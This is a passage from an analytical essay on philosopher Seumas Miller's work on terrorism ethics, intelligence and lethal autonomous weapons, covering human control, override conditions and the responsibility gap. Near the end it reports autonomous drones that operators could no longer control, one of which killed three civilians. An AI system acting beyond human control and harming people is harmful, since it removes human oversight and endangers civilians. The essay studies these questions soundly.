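The account is less convincing for soldiers whose war is unjust. If an army's purpose helps to justify its soldiers' killing, it is hard to see what justifies killing by soldiers on the wrong side. In a 2023 exchange with the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, Miller took up the related question of whether opposing combatants are moral equals. He agreed with Steinhoff that a principle of reciprocity applies in war, but argued that such principles hold only in particular circumstances unless convention or law makes them general.

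Another difficulty is that terrorists fit both halves of the account. In a chapter on preventive detention, Miller sets out two arguments. One is that terrorists murder innocent civilians, so the state should put them on trial and punish them as criminals. The other is that members of an organisation engaged in a long armed conflict may in effect be combatants, whom a state can reasonably hold until the fighting stops. The second argument works best for a war with a recognisable end, because members of a group that never surrenders or makes peace may be held for life.

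### The European grant

The European Research Council awarded Miller an Advanced Grant in 2015 to work on such problems in a project he called "Global Terrorism and Collective Moral Responsibility". The grant was €2,479,810, of which Delft received about €2.02 million and Oxford the rest, according to European Commission data copied by Opendata, web and dolomites. The project began in January 2016. Its last reporting period ended in September 2021, nine months after the original closing date, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 4* on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects.

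Miller described the project's basic question as how to fight terrorism without turning evil. The more specific questions were how to define terrorism, which tactics are both effective and morally permissible, and how police, armed forces and intelligence agencies should change so that they can work together without exceeding their proper purposes. The project's premise was that governments, security agencies and citizens share a collective moral responsibility for counter-terrorism.

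Georgetown University in Washington and Charles Sturt University later joined Delft and Oxford as partners. The team held 13 workshops, where philosophers and other academics met police officers, soldiers, intelligence officials and policymakers, and presented 75 papers. It also conducted 25 long interviews in seven countries, including with former heads of intelligence agencies such as the CIA and commanders who had served in Iraq. Two doctoral students completed theses, one on weapons of mass destruction and the other on bulk data collection.

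By the final report the team had published 54 articles, two authored books and four edited ones, with more books on the way. These figures do not show whether any agency changed its practice, and CORDIS expected evidence of the project's impact only in later years.

Miller concluded that each tactic the team examined infringes some right, such as the right to life, free movement or privacy, but could be justified under limited conditions. In CORDIS's *Ensuring counterterrorism strategies and tactics are ethical*, he gives the example of operations to capture or kill a terrorist. The attackers should be nearly certain of the identity and location of an important target, and the risk to innocent civilians should be close to zero. Miller cites the killing of Osama bin Laden as a model case.

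He insists that guidelines are not enough, because someone independent must be able to check whether officials followed them. In the project's 2021 volume *Counter-Terrorism*, Mary DeRosa and Mitt Regan examine this problem in American drone strikes. The United States had adopted stricter standards as policy, but not as law. Critics replied that outsiders could not hold the government to these standards because it did not disclose how it applied them to particular strikes. If the critics are right, the public could not tell whether a strike met all of Miller's conditions.

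He also recommended that social media users register with an independent statutory authority after an identity check. Registration would make networks of fake accounts harder to run, but people with good reasons for anonymity would have to trust the authority with their names.

### The 2021 volumes

*Counter-Terrorism* (Miller, Henschke and Feltes 2021) brought together much of the project's work. Miller and Feltes begin with the complaint that one man's terrorist is another man's freedom fighter. They define terrorism as a strategy of violence, by a state or anyone else, that meets four conditions. It aims to seriously harm people who are not combatants, human rights violators or violent revolutionaries. It consists of acts that ought to be crimes. Its users intend it to terrorise a group for a political purpose, and it relies on enough publicity to spread fear through that group.

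The definition has the advantage of applying to governments. It also excludes a murder that the killers keep entirely secret, even if their motive was political. But it will not end the old argument over who counts as a terrorist. A bomber who regards his victims as human rights violators will deny that he is one, and answering him requires showing that he is wrong about the victims.

Another of Miller's chapters discusses stings, in which undercover officers offer a suspect the chance to take part in a fake attack. If the suspect would never have attempted a real one, the officers have treated him unjustly and prevented nothing.

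Miller and Feltes also apply the theory of joint action to the security agencies. They argue that effective counter-terrorism requires a "web of prevention", in which police, banks, other businesses and members of the public each do part of the work. Feltes uses the example of phosphine, a toxic gas, to show that companies and ordinary citizens may have to report what they notice. This extends Miller's view naturally, but it again raises his difficulty about organisations. A shop assistant who fills in a form about a chemical sale may not be thinking of preventing terrorism, and it is doubtful how much of the joint responsibility for a later attack she would bear if she forgot to fill it in.

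Adam Henschke, an applied ethicist at the Australian National University who works on technology and national security, was on the grant's research team. Besides co-editing *Counter-Terrorism*, he edited *Counter-Terrorism, Ethics, and Technology* (2021) with Miller, Alastair Reed and Scott Robbins. Miller also edited *Global Jihadist Terrorism* (2021) with Paul Burke and Doaa Elnakhala.

One of Henschke's two chapters in *Counter-Terrorism* concerns online terrorist propaganda. Liberals in the tradition of John Stuart Mill tend to think that citizens may argue even for the violent overthrow of their government. This view is compatible with forbidding an officer to order his subordinates to commit terrorism, because an order is more than an opinion. Henschke considers whether the same reasoning could cover a religious leader whose followers would carry out attacks if he directed them to.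 If so, a law against such directives might not infringe free speech. The argument would depend largely on proof that the followers obey, which is harder to establish for an online audience than for an army.

Henschke's other chapter is about agencies combining information. A person's purchases, journeys and messages may each reveal very little, but together they can reveal a great deal, with consequences for both privacy and security. Henschke suggests that keeping information apart could ease some of the conflict between civil liberties and national security. But an agency looking for a plot often wants to combine information because of how much it would reveal, which is also why an innocent person would object.

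## Cybersecurity, intelligence, autonomous weapons and present roles, 2018 to 2026

During the European project on terrorism, Miller also worked on the ethics of spying. According to his undated Charles Sturt University staff profile, *Professor Seumas Miller*, he was first chief investigator on an Australian Research Council grant on national security intelligence. With Mitt Regan and Patrick Walsh he edited *National Security Intelligence and Ethics* (2021), a collection by academics and intelligence practitioners. In *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory*, a journal article of the same year, he argued that the principles of just war theory, which some writers had used to judge intelligence work, fit spying badly. Soldiers may not deliberately attack civilians, but intelligence officers often have good reason to collect information about them, and collecting it does not in itself kill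 anyone.

Miller and the legal scholar Marcus Smith wrote about facial recognition in *Biometric Identification, Law and Ethics* (2021). They accept that police can use the technology to solve crimes, but only under laws that protect privacy and make the police answerable to the public. In later work on regulating technology, they apply Miller's theory of institutions, under which a regulator would consider an institution's purpose before deciding which technology it may use. The regulator might, for example, allow a face-matching system at a border checkpoint but not in a school.

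In *Cybersecurity, Ethics and Collective Responsibility* (2024), Miller and the computer scientist Terry Bossomaier treat online security as a collective moral responsibility, which governments, companies and ordinary users can meet only through suitable institutions. A hospital might lose its records because a clerk opened an infected attachment, a software firm left a known flaw unrepaired, and the managers kept no backups. None of them caused the loss alone, but any of them could have prevented or reduced it.

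### Machines and moral reasons

Weapons can also use facial recognition software to find people to kill. Miller discussed such weapons in *Shooting to Kill* (2016), an April 2025 policy note and an October 2025 article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. He defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one that, once programmed and activated, can find, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

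His case against letting such weapons operate without human control begins with the claim that computers are not conscious and care about nobody, so they cannot recognise innocence or a duty of mercy, or act for the sake of either. An engineer can only make a machine follow a non-moral substitute for a moral rule. Miller (2025) gives the example of a robot that shoots only at two-legged figures who carry weapons, wear light blue and have no other two-legged figures near them. It would presumably shoot a soldier trying to surrender with a rifle still on his back.

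Miller contrasts war with chess, which has a fixed board and exact rules. In war, commanders have to judge whether an attack is proportionate, and they cannot do this by counting likely deaths alone. The acceptable risk to civilians depends partly on what is morally at stake in winning the battle, which reasonable people can dispute.

He expects the stand-ins to keep failing because moral properties do not reduce to physical ones. From this he infers that there is probably no robust correlation between the two, even a statistical one. The inference is doubtful. Most philosophers who reject reduction still accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. A good enough learner might therefore pick up the pattern even if nobody can write it down as a rule. People detect sarcasm by ear, for example, though nobody can define it in terms of sound waves.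 Human soldiers also rely only on their senses and what others tell them when they judge that somebody is innocent.

Miller adds that strenuous efforts have not found any such correlation, but the work he cites dates from 2010. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate moral advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and from the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is some evidence that a machine can track moral judgements, at least in text. But the ratings partly measure how persuasive the advice is, and the people who wrote to the column had already put the relevant facts into words, whereas a drone has to find them in an infrared image.

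Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse a model's advice on a dilemma. This finding is more favourable to Miller, because such a model is responding to the wording as well as to the moral facts, though later models may do better. Miller could well be right about the weapons that armies have now, but irreducibility does not show that he is. He would need evidence about how particular machines perform.

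The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks a machine does not have to understand morality. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until a target is confirmed, and it does not shoot out of fear or revenge. Arkin cited an American military survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians.

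Miller compares machines with competent and morally responsible soldiers, while Arkin compares them with the soldiers armies actually have. Arkin's comparison seems more relevant to civilians in a war zone, though he was making a prediction rather than reporting a result.

Miller also argues that a machine cannot fill a combatant's role, however well it performs. The role consists of rights and duties, many of them moral, such as the right to shoot enemy combatants, and a machine can have neither rights nor duties. A court cannot convict a machine either, because machines have no intentions. Miller says corporations are different because they consist partly of people whose actions make up the corporation's actions.

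If Miller is right about machines, the argument about roles shows that a robot is not a soldier, but not that it is wrong for a soldier to use one. A landmine has no rights or duties either, and people object to landmines because of what they do to those who step on them. The remaining questions are whether the people who use an autonomous weapon control it and whether they are responsible for what it does.

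### Control and the responsibility gap

Many governments and campaigners say that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) points out that the phrase can mean either that the control is effective or that a morally responsible person exercises it and acts rightly.

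Some weapons can adjust themselves in response to what they encounter, which makes them harder to predict. Miller argues that this does not rule out meaningful human control, because control comes in degrees and the loss may be small enough to accept. Whether it is depends largely on whether the makers stop the weapon from learning during a mission, how far it can travel, how large its payload is, whether civilians are nearby and what is at stake. He thinks Ukraine might be justified in using a small autonomous drone against soldiers in trenches that civilians left long ago, but that a nuclear-armed autonomous weapon would be unconscionable, however reliable its makers thought it was.

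Miller uses his theory of joint action to explain who is responsible when a drone crew kills someone. In his example, a soldier reports that a man is digging in the ground, apparently to lay a bomb. A drone sends its crew close-up video from several angles. The analysts correctly judge that the man is a terrorist laying a bomb, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Although the analysts aim to find something out and the operator aims to hit a target, they are taking part in one joint action. On his account, everyone from the soldier on the ground to the operator is therefore jointly morally responsible for the killing, though military rules might assign institutional responsibility to the commander alone.

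In the October article, Miller reduces the crew to one analyst and one operator, then imagines robots in both jobs. The two people share an interdependent end, that the man should die if and only if they know he is laying a bomb. The robots have no such shared end, since the robot operator fires only if the robot analyst identifies the man, but the analyst could identify him whether or not the operator fired. Each robot has only the goal that somebody programmed into it, so they do not perform a joint action. An engineer could make the dependence mutual by having the analyst report only when the operator was ready to fire. Miller would still deny that the robots acted jointly, so his argument depends more on his view that machines do not have ends in the full sense than on the missing interdependence.

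Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. He thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose badly, and they cannot foresee every choice. The commander does not control which target a truly autonomous weapon picks. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

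Miller argues that politicians and commanders who deploy an unpredictable weapon are morally responsible for the unjust harm that follows if they knew or should have known the risk. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew the risk share the responsibility. In April he wrote without qualification that there is no moral responsibility gap, but in October he added "arguably" to the claim.

The more cautious wording seems right. Miller's answer works well when the commander was reckless. But suppose the weapon passed thorough tests, the commander used it carefully, and it still destroyed a bus full of civilians. The commander is responsible for deploying it, but perhaps not to blame for the deaths. Miller can accept this, because he distinguishes responsibility from blame. Sparrow could reply that this is the gap he meant. But well-made artillery shells can also go astray through no one's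 fault, and few people conclude that armies may never fire them. Autonomous weapons may make such deaths more common and their causes harder to trace, but it is not obvious that they create a new kind of moral problem.

Miller accepts that there may be a legal gap, and he thinks governments can close it by redesigning military roles. They could decide in advance that analysts, operators and commanders will be jointly liable for certain outcomes, with heavier penalties for commanders. He would also consider criminal liability for a whole unit, possibly including members who failed to report what others were doing.

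### Overriding a weapon

Miller's verdicts depend on what the people using a weapon can do once it is active.

| Weapon | What the operator can do | Miller's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Must approve each attack | Permissible in principle in war, within the laws of war, and preferable wherever it is fit for the job |
| Human on the loop | Can override the weapon | Permissible in some cases, under restrictive conditions |
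| Human out of the loop | Can do neither | Governments should prohibit it |

Miller would not allow police to use autonomous weapons in an orderly country at peace. He thinks a weapon with a human in the loop might be justified in lawless areas outside a theatre of war, for example against a senior terrorist leader, if the crew is certain of the target and no civilians are close.

An in-the-loop weapon might search a vast forest for a camouflaged vehicle. An analyst would check close-up images to verify that enemy soldiers were in it, and the commander would then tell the operator to lock the weapon onto the vehicle. The machine searches and steers, which it does better than people, but people decide whether to attack.

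There is not always time for that. In the April note, Miller imagines a naval vessel under attack from a squadron of manned aircraft, with no civilians in the area. Human gunners cannot select and hit so many attackers quickly enough, but an automated anti-aircraft system can. A built-in delay lets somebody stop the system before it fires. The operator can override it at any point in the engagement, most importantly at the beginning, when it is about to respond to an apparent attack. Miller does not require a separate human judgement about every aircraft after that.

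He sets four conditions for the kind of override he has in mind:

1. The operator can shut the weapon down.
2. The operator can take over from the machine and control the weapon directly, for instance if it goes haywire.
3. The weapon performs much worse as a weapon under human control than under machine control.
4. Shutting it down leaves the ship's forces no worse off than if they had never switched on machine control.

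The third condition describes the situation rather than anything the operator can do, and explains why the crew has a reason to leave the machine in charge. The fourth is demanding because shutting the system down halfway through an attack may leave the crew worse off than if they had worked the guns themselves from the start.

Miller calls the case a dilemma. Without the weapon the crew cannot defend the ship, but the system might mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's. He thinks using the weapon seems justified in these conditions, and that the commanders who decide to deploy it are jointly responsible for the result, good or bad. An operator who fails to stop it when he should is responsible too. Because commanders can foresee such attacks, they ought to plan for them, and the plan gives them a joint responsibility they did not have before.

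In a harder case from the October article, a single attacker approaches with civilians close by, and the operator has time to press the override but not to judge properly whether to press it. Miller says that deploying the weapon could still be justified, depending on what is at stake. This weakens his distinction between human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop weapons, because an operator who can only guess has very little control, yet Miller would ban an otherwise identical weapon that lacked the override.

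### Control without an override

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can keep meaningful control of a weapon even when nobody can recall it (Wood 2026, published online in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025). He is mainly answering campaign groups that want control over each individual attack, and an account of control that Miller's Delft colleague Jeroen van den Hoven wrote with Filippo Santoni de Sio. But his argument also applies to Miller's prohibition.

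Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it at night, limit its range, and require several sensors to agree before it fires. Once sent, the weapon carries out decisions the commander has already made. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" and compares it to a grenade, which a soldier controls by deciding when and where to throw it. He excludes weapons that learn in the field and assumes that users are trying to obey the law.

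Miller finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. One reason to do so is that an override usually needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam. Another, which Wood mentions, is that some existing missile defences have to react without waiting for a person. Miller already concedes a good deal to this argument in his naval case, since the crew's important decisions are to deploy the system and to let it start. They still disagree about the value of being able to stop it. Circumstances can change after launch, and even a commander who has planned carefully may learn something new.

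Wood also raises an objection to preferring weapons with a human in the loop. Some military software recommends targets, which tired or hurried analysts may simply accept. Wood says they have then handed over their will to the machine, even though they approve every strike. Miller recognises the danger and wants analysts to be trained to resist it. If the training fails, a person in the loop may exercise less control than Wood's tank commander.

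A Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows where the two views differ. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a group of drones that their operators could no longer control. Their developers had trained them to attack fuel canisters. One miscalculated its path near a petrol station and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. On Wood's account, the people who sent the drones had control and misused it, because they could have chosen the target and place more carefully. Miller would presumably hold the same people responsible, and would add that they should not have used a weapon nobody could call off. An override would have saved the civilians only if an operator had seen them in time.

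### The Global Commission and the United Nations

Miller wrote the April 2025 note for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023. According to Charles Sturt University's *Exploring Ethics in a Complex World* (November 2025), he belonged to the commission's Expert Advisory Group and presented his paper at a meeting in Edinburgh.

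The commission's main report, *Responsible by Design*, calls for developers and armed forces to build legal and ethical compliance into AI systems from the earliest stage. This resembles the approach to design that Miller had worked on at Delft. However, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, the commission's secretariat, says that the conclusions are those of the chair and commissioners alone, although the experts' notes informed parts of the report.

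Accounts of the report's launch differ. Charles Sturt University says the Dutch prime minister launched it in September 2025 at the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to HCSS, the prime minister, Dick Schoof, announced it at a Security Council debate on 24 September. *Responsible by Design* (2025), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), also gives 24 September as the publication date. The First Committee event was on 16 October. The UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2025), described it as "marking the launch", which may explain the confusion.

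Governments have not adopted the prohibition Miller wants. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, with two years to draw up a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

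### Hiroshima and present posts

In August 2026 Miller spoke in Hiroshima about dual-use research, including experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, AI-generated pathogens, and nuclear technology. Charles Sturt University's *Prof Seumas Miller Presents at Hiroshima University’s University Presidents’ Peace Conference* (2026) places the talk at the presidents' conference. He probably gave it at an expert meeting the day before, on 5 August, because Hiroshima University's *Past Conference* lists Charles Sturt among the participants in that meeting but not in the conference. The organisers have invited him to speak again in 2027.

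Miller's main post is still at Charles Sturt University, which he represented at Hiroshima. According to the biography in his April 2025 policy note, he is professor of philosophy at the university's Australian Graduate School of Policing and Security in Canberra. He is also a Distinguished Research Fellow at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, according to Charles Sturt's November 2025 article.

His position at Delft is less clear. The April 2025 biography calls him a Visiting Researcher at the university's Digital Ethics Centre, as does an undated one on HCSS's *Responsible by Design* (2025). His October 2025 article lists only Charles Sturt and Oxford.
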